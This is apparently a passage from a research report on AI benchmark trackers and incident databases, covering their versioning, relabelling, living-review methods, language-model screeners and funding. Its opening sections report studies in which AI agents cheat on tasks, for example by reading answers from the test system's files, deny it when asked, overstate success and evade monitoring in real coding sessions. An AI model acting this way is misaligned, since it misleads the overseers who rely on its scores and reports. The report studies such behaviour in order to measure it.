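Other researchers have found very different rates of cheating with different tasks. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks that allowed shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and the best of them never cheated. But in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that all five leading models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked.

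The wording of the instructions also has a large effect on how often models cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% with no warning to 8.5% with the strictest warning, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. However, four models cheated more when warned. Two trackers using identical tasks could therefore rank the models differently if only one included a warning.

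Other agents' behaviour may matter even more, and tests of agents working alone would not measure its effect. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when they had no teammates' work to look at, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

Gray Swan's scores are best used to compare models given the same opportunities to cheat. They don't forecast how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because researchers design the scenarios to offer those opportunities. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of overstating success in about 2% of them and of evading monitoring in roughly another 2%. Those figures aren't directly comparable with Gray Swan's, because the behaviours and mix of models differ.

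### Objections to the scores

Contamination is the most familiar objection. If a test's questions or answers get into a model's training data, a high score may show only that the model has seen them before. Developers can also tune a model for well-known tests without leaking any questions. Epoch AI concedes that such tuning makes the ECI overestimate some models. Its main ECI page also says that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, seem to tune for tests more aggressively, so the index may understate how far behind those models are.

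Artificial Analysis and Gray Swan rely more on secrecy. Tests with private questions or withheld answers make up 60% of version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, according to EconoTimes' *AI Index Update Bases 60% on Private Tests or Held-Out Answers* (2026). Gray Swan keeps its test items private. Secrecy is a reasonable defence, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair or the scenarios realistic.

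Secrecy also can't stop an agent from finding the answer during the test. Kouremetis found that, in runs without a warning, models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% legitimately. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from files in the testing system. An earlier audit by the US standards agency had found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs from a cybersecurity benchmark, so a low rate of detected cheating may mean that nobody looked closely enough. To know what capability scores mean, curators would need to read the transcripts as well as count the passes.

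Each way of dealing with saturated tests has a drawback. Epoch can keep old tests because they still separate older models, but it then has to link the tests correctly. Artificial Analysis replaces solved tests, so its new scores aren't comparable with earlier ones. METR has to find longer tasks and work out how long they take people, which gets slower and more expensive as the tasks get longer.

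Results supplied by developers are mainly a problem for the ECI. Developers may publish only their best scores. Epoch replies that it and the independent leaderboards report results regardless of outcome, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. A new model needs only four results to enter, and the calculation treats a test nobody ran the same as one whose result the developer chose not to publish. The bias should shrink as independent results arrive, so there is good reason to be cautious about an ECI score in the first weeks after a release.

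Differences in test settings can change scores even when testers report their results honestly. Epoch AI ran one model 16 times on a test and got an average of 0.55, with a margin of 0.03, which didn't match other published scores for the model. Epoch AI attributed the difference to settings but couldn't identify the exact cause, because testers often don't report their prompts or the "temperature", which controls how random a model's answers are. It lists better infrastructure for like-for-like comparisons as work still to be done. The organisations that run all their own tests avoid most of this problem at any one time, but their settings can still change over time, as they did when METR changed its software and Artificial Analysis adopted new graders.

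Some tests are faulty. In October 2026, Epoch launched an initiative to audit benchmarks (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Later that month, Mantell and Stewart (2026, in *The Epoch Brief*) reported new verdicts on four benchmarks, one "Verified" and three "Flawed". Another four didn't provide enough information to judge. Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how many of the ECI's 41 have serious errors, but only one clearly passed, which is a good reason to audit the rest.

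## How versions, corrections and deletions are recorded

METR and Artificial Analysis number the versions of their scores, so readers can tell when the method has changed. Most changes to a living database are smaller and have no version number. An editor adds an old case, corrects a date or removes a mistake, and the totals change. Anyone checking a published figure then needs a copy of the database as it was when the author used it.

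For a study of harm to workers, Ledford downloaded the whole AIID on 1 August 2024. Anyone with a copy from that day can repeat the keyword searches and should get the same matches. AIM also had a bulk download, but it left out the field for affected groups, so Ledford had to take the 600 worker entries from the website's search page. The OECD has since been relabelling entries from that period, so the same search today could easily give a different number.

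*Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2026) is even harder to check. Its researchers copied 3,494 incidents from AIM's website in October 2024, but they cite the site as accessed on 20 December 2025, by which time AIM was using different software. AIM's developers had counted 12,883 incidents and hazards by the end of August 2024, and the paper's account of its data collection doesn't explain why its total is so much lower. The paper also describes a 4.6-fold rise in monthly incidents after the release of ChatGPT, but its figures of 12.0 and 95.9 a month give an eightfold rise. Readers can find that error from the paper alone, but they would need the October 2024 data to recount the incidents.

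### What each curator keeps

| Database | Copies available | Public record of changes | If an entry proves wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Dated snapshots of the whole database | Lists of new records, editor's notes, redirects from merged records | Editors revise, reclassify or remove it |
| AIM | Search results, up to 100 at a time | General description of the change of method | No procedure in the methodology |
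| MIT AI Risk Repository | Numbered versions | Announcements of what each version adds | No procedure in the announcement of Version 4 |
| Epoch AI's model data | Download of the current data | Changelog for documentation and fields | Under the 2024 guide, reviewers mark it "Wrong", which hides it from the public view of notable models |

The AIID has the best arrangements of the four. Besides the snapshots, its editors publish roundups of new records. For example, the AI Incident Database (2025) listed every record number added in December 2024 and January 2025, so a researcher can work out roughly when a record entered the database. The roundups don't help with records that editors later changed or removed.

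MIT's version numbers help readers spot outdated figures even on MIT's own pages. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *December 2025 Update* (2025) announces Version 4 and names the nine frameworks it adds, but further down it still gives the pre-update total of 65 frameworks instead of 74. The announcement lists only additions, so readers can't tell whether the curators also merged or removed rows, which might explain why the four versions' additions sum to more than the current total.

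A May 2026 copy of Epoch AI's changelog had three entries, covering changes such as a new definition of the confidence labels and a new formula for the power used in training. None concerns an individual model, so the curators could revise their estimate for GPT-4, and with it the growth trend, without recording the change there. The entries also don't mention the higher citation threshold for notable models.

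### Late additions to past years

The most quoted yearly totals for AI incidents come from Stanford's AI Index, which takes them from the AIID. Stanford HAI warns in a footnote that the numbers are continually updated, "including for previous years", and may not match those on the AIID's site. In the preceding footnote, it gives the AIID's "stable incident records" as a reason for using the database. These statements can both be true, because individual records may hardly change while the yearly totals keep growing.

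The incident total for 2024 should show how much difference this makes. *Number of reported AI incidents, 2012-2024* (Wanyoike, 2025) gives it as 233, citing the 2025 edition of the AI Index. The 2026 edition still gives 233 for 2024, and gives 362 for 2025. The AIID's editors have probably added 2024 incidents between the two editions, since they often work through old news, so Stanford HAI may have kept the earlier figure and only added the new year. Comparing the number of incidents dated 2024 in an AIID snapshot from early 2025 with the number in a current one would show whether the total has changed.

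The answer affects the growth rate. The rise from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025 is 55%. If editors had since found another 40 incidents from 2024, that year's total would be 273 and the rise only 33%. But that comparison would be uneven, because editors had had less time to add late reports for 2025. The fairest comparison uses each year's total at the same age, such as two months after the year ended. If Stanford HAI did reuse the old figure, it made roughly this comparison, perhaps unintentionally.

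Authors who combine editions can overlook these differences. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) gives 149 incidents for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025. The apparently steady increases of 56% and 55% may not be comparable. The 2023 total had probably had an extra year to grow when Stanford HAI compared it with 2024, and the 2024 total may not have had the same time to grow before the comparison with 2025.

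A yearly total can also change when an editor corrects a date. If new evidence shows that a harm began in 2023 rather than 2024, the incident moves from the 2024 total to the 2023 total.

### Merged and renamed entities

The AIID uses shared labels, called entities, for the companies, people, groups and products in its records. Each entity has a page that lists its incidents. Editors sometimes merge two entities after finding that they are the same company under different names.

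Suppose one spelling of a developer's name appears in 12 incidents, another appears in 9, and 2 of these incidents list both. Merging the spellings gives the developer 19 incidents, which could move it up several places in a ranking of companies even though nothing new has happened. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers about this and advise them to record the date of the data they use.

The merge tool suggests pairs of entities with similar names, but an editor has to decide whether they are the same. The editor picks one entity to keep, and the software replaces the other wherever it appears and redirects its old page. Editors can't undo this through the ordinary interface. If someone merges a subsidiary with its parent company by mistake, separating them may require restoring part of the database. The redirect shows that there was a merge, but a researcher would need snapshots from before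 and after it to see which incidents moved.

Counts also change when editors revise old labels. For example, some older records list a product as a developer, and under the current guide, editors should move the product to the field for AI systems. Atherton and McGregor want any broad clean-up to have a defined scope and a "recoverable change record". This is sensible, but it would help outsiders more if the AIID published those records.

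### AIM's new classifier

The OECD replaced AIM's software in November 2024, which was probably the biggest change to any of these databases. The replacement changed both the definition of an incident and the text that the software reads.

The old software processed one sentence at a time. It picked out two named things, such as Tesla and Autopilot, and estimated the probability that the sentence described an AI incident involving both. Its developers trained it on 766 examples of incidents and 996 counterexamples. The OECD's description of this method defines an incident or hazard loosely enough to include "deviations from expected performance". The language models that replaced the old software process event summaries and whole articles, and apply the OECD's narrower definitions.

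*Pojavljanje incidentov ob uporabi Umetne Inteligence* (Grobelnik, Massri and colleagues, 2024), a Slovenian paper by researchers who helped to develop AIM, gives examples of what the old software let in. One entry was about Apple developing an "AI personality" to replace its assistant Siri. A search for incidents in Slovenia returned two, one of which concerned Microsoft's carbon emissions and matched because an article remarked that the company used more electricity than Slovenia.

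The OECD is now applying the new method to the older entries, and many of them seem to have disappeared. AIM had 12,883 incidents and hazards at the end of August 2024, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* found 14,530 in spring 2026, a net increase of only 1,647 in about 20 months. Yet Stanford HAI reports that AIM averaged 326 incidents a month over the six months to January 2026, which is nearly 2,000 in those six months alone, not counting hazards.

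The total grew so little that older entries must have been removed. If AIM had added 10 entries a day, the lower of the two rates the OECD gives, it would have gained about 6,000 over the period. More than 4,000 older entries, about a third of the August 2024 total, would then have been removed. This estimate is rough because the OECD's methodology gives no figure for removals. The estimate also can't distinguish entries that the new software rejected from duplicates that it merged.

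Removing bad entries makes AIM more accurate, but it also changes the trend. Suppose AIM once listed 1,000 entries for 2023 and now lists 2,000 for 2025. If relabelling removed a third of the 2023 entries, the count would appear to have tripled rather than doubled. Until the OECD finishes relabelling, the measured increase will also depend on which months it has done so far.

The two periods may still not be fully comparable. The OECD describes relabelling the incidents and hazards that AIM had already collected, which can remove entries the old software wrongly accepted but can't recover events it missed. Unless the OECD also searches the old news again, the totals for earlier years can only fall, and the later increase will look steeper than it was. Running both methods on the same few months of news and publishing both totals would show how much of the increase came from the new software.

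### When an entry's central claim collapses

Suppose a politician dismisses an embarrassing video as a deepfake and newspapers repeat the claim. A month later, forensic experts show that the video is genuine. A database that recorded the video as a deepfake now wrongly lists it as an AI incident.

Atherton and McGregor's rule is that while the facts are in dispute, editors should revise the record to show the uncertainty, for example by attributing the finding to someone in the title. If no evidence of AI involvement remains, editors may reclassify the record or remove it from the incident collection. Removal seems right for this video, because no AI system contributed to the harm.

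It's less clear what the public would see afterwards. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to correct errors transparently and to add a note if they change which event a record covers. They don't mention listing removed records or leaving a notice in their place. A merged record leaves a redirect, but a deleted one might leave only a missing number, with no explanation of what it contained or why it was removed. The most reliable way to find deletions is to compare an old snapshot with a newer one.

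AIM is less likely to correct the mistake at all. News that the video is genuine would arrive after the four-day window, so the software would probably give it a separate entry or filter it out as unrelated. The OECD warns users that it doesn't independently verify the information and that AIM may contain errors, but AIM's methodology has no step for correcting or withdrawing an entry. In 2024, Grobelnik and colleagues suggested that AIM could check reports against several independent sources, use software that detects fake news, and have people verify entries. The current methodology uses none of these to check whether a story is true.

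A row in the MIT repository records what an author wrote, so it stays accurate even if the risk turns out to be imaginary. Epoch AI can replace a bad compute estimate with a better one, but anyone who used the old number will need their own copy of the old data to work out why their results have changed.

A false entry may blame a company or person for something that never happened, which is a good reason to delete it. Replacing it with a short public notice that gives the record number, the date of removal and the reason would avoid naming anyone and help researchers who had already counted the entry.

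### Citing a live figure

A figure from AIM goes out of date within a day. The OECD listed about 18,935 entries when the newest was dated 10 November 2026, and the OECD's count had reached about 19,660 by 5 December, which is 29 more a day. Someone who cites a number like this should record:

- the date they looked it up, and the version or snapshot date if there is one
- what they counted, such as incidents, hazards or reports
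- any filters they used, including the range of dates
- how they dated incidents and whether they merged duplicates
- a link to an archived copy, or a file of their own if no archive exists

Abraham and colleagues cover the first two points in one sentence by reporting that the AIID held 1,200 incidents with 5,300 reports on 13 October 2025. The rule for dates matters most when a study combines databases. *Whose Risks Count?* dates an incident to when the harm began if the records give that date, and otherwise uses the database's own date, so its yearly totals may not match those of any database it draws on.

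A link to the live page doesn't preserve the data being cited. Stanford HAI links to an AIM search with the filters built into the web address, which is helpful, but anyone who follows the link later will apply those filters to different data. The suggested citation in Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) is better. It names the AIID as the original source and the AI Index as the intermediary, gives the retrieval date, and links to a copy of the page archived on 4 March 2026.

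## What living systematic reviews do and which of their methods transfer

Medical researchers also have to keep summaries of fast-moving evidence current, and they have documented a method for doing so, called the living systematic review. After publishing a review, they keep searching for evidence and update the review when the evidence changes.

*Living Systematic Reviews* (Elliott, Turner and colleagues, 2014) proposed the approach because ordinary reviews are often out of date. More than a year commonly passes between a review's last search and its publication. For research on brain and spinal injuries, the median delay between a study's publication and its appearance in a review was between 2.5 and 6.5 years. Two years after publication, 23% of the reviews without updates lacked evidence that would have substantively changed their conclusions.

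Delay is a smaller problem for the AI databases, since AIM's software processes most news within days. The databases' curators have more to learn from how systematic reviewers record their searches, check each other's decisions and report how certain they are.

### When a question deserves a living review

Cochrane (2019), an international network that produces reviews of health research, sets three conditions for a living review:

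- the question is a priority for people who have decisions to make
- the existing evidence leaves important uncertainty
- new research is on its way that could change the conclusion

All three conditions must hold. If a treatment clearly works, further trials don't justify the effort of keeping the review up to date, however many are under way. The team also needs enough people to keep going, including someone who can run the searches every month.

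"AI risk" is too broad to be a review question, but some narrower questions would qualify for a living review. One example is how often chatbots encourage self-harm. Lawmakers want to know, the best estimate so far depends on one company's tests of its own models, and developers keep releasing new models. A living review of that question could use incident records as one of several sources. The databases would still be needed to collect harms that nobody has thought to ask about yet.

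### From protocol to retirement

Authors first publish a protocol. It sets out the usual rules about which studies qualify, as well as how often they will search, what will prompt a new version and when they will stop. Authors who made these decisions later could search again after a disappointing result, or stop after a pleasing one, without noticing their own bias.

Cochrane requires monthly searches of the main research databases and trial registries. For each search, someone records the source, the date, the number of results and the decision on each result. At least two authors should be available to screen the results. In Cochrane's pilot reviews, processing a month's search took an information specialist between 30 minutes and six hours, not counting the authors' screening.

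The authors then do one of three things:

1. If they find nothing new, they add a dated note saying so.
2. If they find evidence that is unlikely to change the conclusions, they note how many studies are waiting and add them later.
3. If the evidence is likely to matter, they warn readers that an update is coming, then publish a full new version.

Nobody has established how large a change in the results should trigger an update, so reviewers must judge which changes matter. One covid-19 review quoted in *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)* (Akl, Khabsa and colleagues, 2024) listed its triggers in advance. The reviewers planned to search every day, update their website every week, and republish the full review at least every six months, or sooner if a critical finding or its certainty changed or a new serious side effect appeared.

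Reviewers usually rate the certainty of evidence with GRADE, which has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Reviewers lower the rating if the trials were badly run, had conflicting results, were too small to give a precise answer or tested something slightly different from what the reviewers wanted to know. They also lower it if researchers probably left unfavourable results unpublished.

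A GRADE certainty rating applies to the whole body of evidence on one outcome, not to a single study. The same ten trials could provide high-certainty evidence that a drug lowers fever but low-certainty evidence that it saves lives. In a living review, the rating also helps authors decide when to stop updating, because new trials are unlikely to overturn a high-certainty conclusion.

A team may also stop updating a review because the reasons for starting no longer apply. The question may no longer matter, or new research may have stopped appearing. Money or staff may also run out. Cochrane advises authors to reconsider every year whether a review should stay living, and to tell readers clearly when it no longer is.

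Akl and colleagues extended PRISMA, the standard reporting checklist for systematic reviews, for use with living reviews. The new items cover the schedule, changes to the methods and results, and who worked on each version. Akl and colleagues also ask authors to state whether they applied a change of method to studies already in the review. They looked for a published review that did this, to use as an example, and found none.

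### The danger of repeated looks

If reviewers repeat a significance test whenever new trials arrive, frequent updates raise the chance of a false positive. When a drug does nothing, a single test at the 5% level will still show an effect one time in twenty. With five tests, each after an equal amount of new data, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%, and with ten it is about 19%.

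Five unrelated tests would give an even higher figure:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

The figure for repeated reviews is lower because each analysis includes all the earlier data, so the false positives tend to occur together.

The simplest correction is a stricter threshold. Running five tests at about the 1.6% level instead of 5% brings the overall chance of a false positive back to 5%. Trial sequential analysis varies the threshold instead. Reviewers estimate how much data they need for a firm answer, require very strong results while they have only a fraction of it, and relax the threshold as they approach the full amount. Gluud (2017), who helped develop this method, argued that small amounts of early data also tend to exaggerate a treatment's effect.

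Elliott and colleagues suggested a Bayesian approach as an alternative. The reviewers begin with a stated belief, such as that large effects are rare, and revise it as trials arrive. The estimate then moves only part of the way toward an early, surprising result. But someone has to choose the starting belief, and others may not share it.

A newer method uses e-values, which behave like the winnings of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets, at fair odds, against the claim that a drug does nothing. If the claim is true, the gambler's chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in twenty, no matter how often anyone checks the balance. Reviewers can therefore look at the data whenever they like.

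*Prospective, collaborative approaches to meta-analysis* (Seidler, Godolphin and colleagues, 2026) describes two drawbacks of this approach. Continuous checking reduces the chance of detecting a real effect, so the trials may need more participants. The trial teams also have to keep sharing individual patient data while their trials are running. Researchers have fully implemented the approach only once, for six trials of vaccination among healthcare workers during the covid-19 pandemic.

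#### Why some methodologists reject the corrections

Cochrane asked a panel of experts whether its reviews should use sequential corrections. *Should Cochrane apply error-adjustment methods when conducting repeated meta-analyses?* (Schmid and Chandler) reports that the panel advised against them in most circumstances. The panel thought a review should give the best current estimate and its uncertainty, and that the number of earlier reviews shouldn't affect either.

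The corrections come from clinical trials, where a committee decides in advance when to analyse the data and can stop the trial. Reviewers have no such control, because other people run the trials and decide when to publish them. A review's readers may also need different amounts of evidence. A single threshold may not suit both a patient worried about side effects and a health service worried about cost. The panel also found that sequential methods have serious limitations when the true effect varies between studies, as it often does.

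The panel also wanted reviewers to stop giving yes-or-no verdicts on whether a treatment has an effect. The argument is convincing for careful readers, but Gluud's worry still applies when a journalist or official treats the first significant result as a discovery.

AI databases have a similar problem, even though their curators rarely run formal tests. If each of AIM's 14 themes independently had a 5% probability of showing a "significant" rise by chance, the probability of at least one false rise would be 51%. Checking every month would raise that probability further. An analyst who reports a striking rise should therefore say how many themes and periods they checked.

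### How living reviews have fared

In *Living systematic review* (2017), the method's developers hypothesised that continual updating would be feasible with reasonable resources. The pandemic tested this. *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive* (Heron, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) found 97 covid-19 reviews labelled as living and published up to 7 November 2022. Only 34 (35%) had been updated even once.

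That figure makes updating look slightly rarer than it is, because some of the reviews were only months old. The paper's breakdown by date shows that 29 of the 59 reviews first published before July 2021, about half, had been updated. (The breakdown adds up to 40 updated reviews rather than 34, so one of the two counts must be wrong.) The search also left out reviews that existed only on websites, where updating may be easier.

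None of the 97 teams had clearly announced that their review was over. A reader who found a review without an update couldn't tell whether the team had found nothing new or had stopped looking. Several teams had also duplicated each other's work, including four that reviewed the accuracy of rapid antigen tests.

Heron and colleagues' own review shows how the work can grow. They wanted to know what proportion of people infected with the coronavirus never develop symptoms. These were the results of their searches:

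| Search date | Records to screen |
|---|---|
| 25 March 2020 | 89 |
| 20 April 2020 | 230 |
| 10 June 2020 | 688 |
| 2 February 2021 | 4,213 |
| 6 July 2021 | 3,018 |

The core team of seven couldn't keep up, so from April 2021 it recruited twenty volunteers, who each agreed to work at least three hours a month. The team had to train them, write guidance and build software to distribute the work. It also narrowed the review's scope, for example by leaving out small studies of single families.

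The results of the last search appeared as a preprint almost seven months later and in a journal after more than ten months. By then, this living review was nearly as delayed as the ordinary reviews that Elliott and colleagues had criticised.

The studies disagreed more with each update, and the team couldn't explain most of the disagreement. From the fifth version on, it reported the spread of results instead of a single combined percentage. The protocol allowed the team to end the review once the estimates were stable or the question no longer mattered, but the estimates were becoming less stable.

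The AI databases have lasted well by this standard. The AIID has gained records since its public launch in 2020. The databases have lasted partly because an editor can add one record without reanalysing all the others, which makes a database easier to maintain than a living systematic review.

### The AI databases against the same steps

The table compares four databases with the main steps of a living review.

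| Step | AIID | AIM | MIT AI Risk Repository | Epoch AI's model data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Detailed entry rules; no search schedule | Published definitions and processing steps | Registered before the first search | Published entry rules and estimation methods |
| Search record | Counts of submissions; no log of searches | Method described; no list of rejected events | Full counts for April 2024; counts of suggestions since | Weekly automated search; no public log |
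| Second reviewer | Editors check submissions; two annotators for CSET's labels | None; language models vote | Two people screened titles; one coded each risk | A reviewer checks entries, under the 2024 guide |
| Certainty rating | Only wording such as "allegedly" | None | None | Confident, likely or speculative |
| Update rule | Whenever someone submits a source | Daily, with a four-day window for each event | Numbered versions at irregular intervals | Prominent models within days, others later |
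| Stopping rule | None stated | None stated | For the original screening only | None stated |

The MIT repository has the best protocol and search record. It began as a systematic review but has continued as a curated list, because every framework added since the first version came from a suggestion. Epoch AI is the only one of the four that routinely gives its entries a certainty rating.

#### What transfers

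A search log would be the easiest improvement. If the AIID has no recent records of harm from credit scoring in Brazil, there may have been no harm, or nobody may have looked for it. A dated note that an editor had searched Portuguese-language news and found nothing would show that someone had looked. Cochrane's authors write such a note every month.

Checking by a second person also transfers, and checking a sample would be enough. If a second editor independently classified five of the roughly 50 records the AIID adds each month, there would be 60 comparisons after a year. An agreement rate of 80% would then have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which is imprecise but better than having no figure. The OECD could do the same for AIM by asking people to check 100 random entries a month.

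Update triggers would help AIM most, because its software stops adding articles to an event after four days. A court ruling, a retraction or a forensic report could reopen an entry. Epoch AI could update an entry when a developer publishes its own compute figure, and MIT's curators could start a new search when suggested frameworks contain risks that don't fit any existing category.

Curators should also state which entries a new rule applies to. The AIID's editors and the OECD both do this, but Akl and colleagues couldn't find a published medical review that did.

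GRADE needs more adaptation because it is designed for a body of studies about one outcome, whereas an incident record describes one event. Editors could instead rate three claims separately: that the event happened, that an AI system was involved, and that the system contributed to the harm. For a genuine video that a politician calls a deepfake, the first rating would be high and the second low. Analysts could keep GRADE's broader approach for conclusions drawn from many records, such as that deepfake fraud is rising.

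The parts of a database need stopping rules, even when the database itself is meant to run indefinitely and doesn't need one. CSET stopped labelling AIID incidents in 2024, and a chart of its labels could easily make it look as if harm ended that year. A notice giving the date the labelling stopped would prevent this.

#### Why pooled effects mostly don't

Many reviews end with a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies into one estimate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 treated patients die in a trial, compared with 70 of 1,000 untreated patients. The treated patients' risk of death is 0.71 times that of the untreated patients. A meta-analysis averages such ratios across trials, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

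An incident database contains only cases where harm occurred. It doesn't record how many people used the system without harm, or what happened to similar people who didn't use it. Its incidents also aren't a sample from any defined population, so averaging them can't produce an estimate of risk, even if more incidents are added.

Reviewers could pool the results of controlled experiments if other teams repeated them. Kouremetis's tests, for example, compared AI agents' cheating on the same tasks with and without a warning, and other teams could run the same comparison. Reviewers would still have to check whether the studies were similar enough to pool, a problem that Heron and colleagues could not overcome.

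### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report falls between an ordinary report and a living review. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the large group of experts who write it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Between the two editions, the group published two shorter "key updates", one in October 2025 on capabilities and their implications for risk, and one in November on technical safeguards and risk management.

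These updates resemble what Akl and colleagues call a partial report, which describes what has changed and refers readers to an earlier version for the rest. Each is a separate, dated document, so the text people cite will not change. Two focused updates also take far less work than monthly searches on every subject in the report.

Experts choose which developments to cover, so when an update doesn't mention a topic, readers can't tell whether the evidence on it has changed. A short table listing each of the main report's conclusions, the date someone last checked it and whether it still holds would solve much of this problem with little work.

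### Language models as screeners

Screening overwhelmed Heron and colleagues, and it is the task for which researchers have most often tried language models. *ARISMA* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) summarises several encouraging results. In one living review, GPT-4o kept every study that people eventually included, and simulations suggested that it would cut the screening work by 65–85%. In a review of opioid policies, GPT-4 recommended excluding 41,742 of 43,480 articles, which left 1,738 for people to read. A check found no wrongly excluded articles, though the true error rate could have been as high as 5%. If that means 5% of the exclusions, up to about 2,100 articles could have been wrongly excluded, which is more than the number left to read.

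Most such tests use academic papers, which have abstracts and fairly standard wording. *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (Shafqat, Patterson and Liss, 2026) tested four AI systems on a mixture closer to what incident editors deal with. Its 244 documents about AI and work included 81 news and blog items and 30 policy briefs. Two experts had independently decided whether to include each document, and they agreed on 92.2% of them.

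GPT-5 had the highest recall, finding 91.8% of the 183 documents the experts kept as relevant, so it would have missed about 15. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest accuracy, at 82.8%, compared with about 75% for a system that accepted every document. Gemini 2.5 Pro (74.2%) and NotebookLM (73.8%) scored slightly below that baseline.

GPT-5 did especially badly on the policy briefs, accepting every one that the experts had rejected. The paper reports its specificity on them as 53.3%, but specificity is the share of irrelevant documents correctly rejected, so it should be zero. The 53.3% is probably GPT-5's accuracy, since it equals 16 correct decisions out of 30.

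Accuracy also varied with the kind of information extracted. All four systems usually got titles and publishers right, but for news items, the three systems with a reported breakdown gave the correct year only 68–74% of the time. An incident database relying on those answers would put many events in the wrong year, so curators should take dates from the publisher's own data where they can. The systems were also better at summarising findings than at identifying a document's limitations.

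These models are older than the best ones available in December 2026, and newer ones may well do better. Shafqat and colleagues designed their procedure so that others could repeat it with new models. This repeatability matters more than the scores, because a curator who changes models needs to know whether the error rate has changed.

#### Safeguards

Moghaddam and Alipour recommend treating a model as an assistant whose work people can inspect and reverse. The protocol should name the model and its version, include its instructions and explain how the team will test it against human decisions. People should approve every decision that could affect the conclusions. The team should record the date of and reason for any change to the model or its role.

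They also recommend a "must-find" set of known studies. If a search written by a model misses any of them, the team should repair the search before using it. The OECD could apply this to AIM by checking each month whether the software had found the AIID's newest incidents. This would catch obvious failures but, like capture–recapture, would miss harm that never reached the press.

Checking what the software rejects is harder. AIM's software starts with about 1,000 AI-related events a day and rejects nearly all of them. If someone read 300 randomly chosen rejected events and found no incidents, up to 1% of all rejected events could still be incidents, or about ten a day. The lower of the OECD's two figures for what AIM adds is also about ten a day, so a convincing check would require people to read thousands of rejected events.

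## Who runs the databases and who pays for them

Search logs, second reviewers and checks on rejected stories all take staff time, and most of these databases have few staff. Much of their money comes from a single philanthropic funder, and some comes from companies whose products the curators measure.

### Who is in charge

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit set up for the purpose, runs the AIID. Its board has three voting members: Patrick Hall, Heather Frase and Kristian Hammond. Sean McGregor, who founded the database, is executive director but has no vote on the board.

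Even fewer people have editorial control. The AI Incident Database's *About* page lists two incident editors, McGregor and Daniel Atherton. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, slides for a US government workshop in May 2026, McGregor (2026) thanks an "AIID Editing Team" whose only member is Atherton. Atherton has submitted roughly half of the database's reports and also teaches English at Georgetown University.

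The AIID gets much of its engineering from the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of UL Research Institutes, a nonprofit that studies safety. The two organisations announced a partnership in February 2024, and UL Research Institutes' *DSRI Partners With Responsible AI Collaborative to Research AI Incidents* explains that the institute took over development of the database's code. The *About* page lists a lead and four engineers at the institute. The list may be out of date, because the page still describes Helen Toner as a member of OpenAI's board, which she left in 2023.

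AIM belongs to the OECD, which is funded by its member governments. The OECD's expert group on AI incidents started the monitor and develops it with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a US charity. The OECD acknowledges this support in its methodology but doesn't give the sum. Software writes AIM's entries, so the people who choose the definitions, the language models and the models' instructions have the editorial power.

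AIAAIC, which Charlie Pownall founded, takes submissions from the public.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative is based at MIT FutureTech, a research group directed by Neil Thompson, and works closely with the University of Queensland. Its *About Us* page lists a core team of eight, including Alexander Saeri, the project director, and Simon Mylius, who leads the AI Incident Tracker. Students, fellows and volunteers also help. A company called Arcola AI built and runs the software that classifies incidents for the tracker, according to the initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*.

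Epoch AI is much larger. According to its *Making sense of AI*, it started in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected information on machine learning models. It became a legally independent nonprofit in early 2025, with a board made up of Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra, Maria de la Lama and its director, Jaime Sevilla. Epoch AI (2026) reports that in 2025 it had 21 full-time staff, raised $10.3 million and spent $5 million.

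METR is also a nonprofit and relies on donations. It has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. It is also one of Epoch's clients and funded work on a software engineering benchmark in 2025.

### One large funder

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, has funded Epoch AI, the MIT group and the AIID. The table totals the grants to Epoch AI and the MIT group, in millions of dollars, using figures from Epoch AI's *Funders* and Open Philanthropy's grants database.

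| Year | Epoch AI | MIT, "AI Trends and Impacts Research" |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | 0.55 |
| 2022 | 1.96 | 13.28 |
| 2023 | 7.11 | 2.91 |
| 2024 | 4.13 | – |
| 2025 | 8.57 | 3.60 |
| 2026 | 26.07 | – |
| Total | 47.85 | 20.34 |

Coefficient Giving accounts for about 96% of the donations to Epoch that have a published sum. The next largest donor, the Survival & Flourishing Fund, has given $646,000. Epoch's list leaves out donations below $70,000 and doesn't say how much clients paid, but clients probably contribute little. The listed donations for 2025 come to almost $10 million of the $10.3 million that Epoch raised that year from donors and clients together. (This assumes that Epoch counted each grant in the year it lists.)

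Losing its main donor would therefore hurt Epoch far more than losing any client, though not immediately. The latest grant, $22.7 million in October 2026, is more than four times what Epoch spent in 2025.

The MIT column is harder to interpret because none of the grant titles mentions the Risk Repository. According to Open Philanthropy, the largest grant covers four years of research led by Thompson on trends in AI and computing. The column shows who has supported Thompson's research, but not what the repository costs or how much of the money reaches it. In May 2025, the AI Risk Repository team was still inviting "funding partnerships" on its form for potential collaborators, where it also warned that it had limited capacity.

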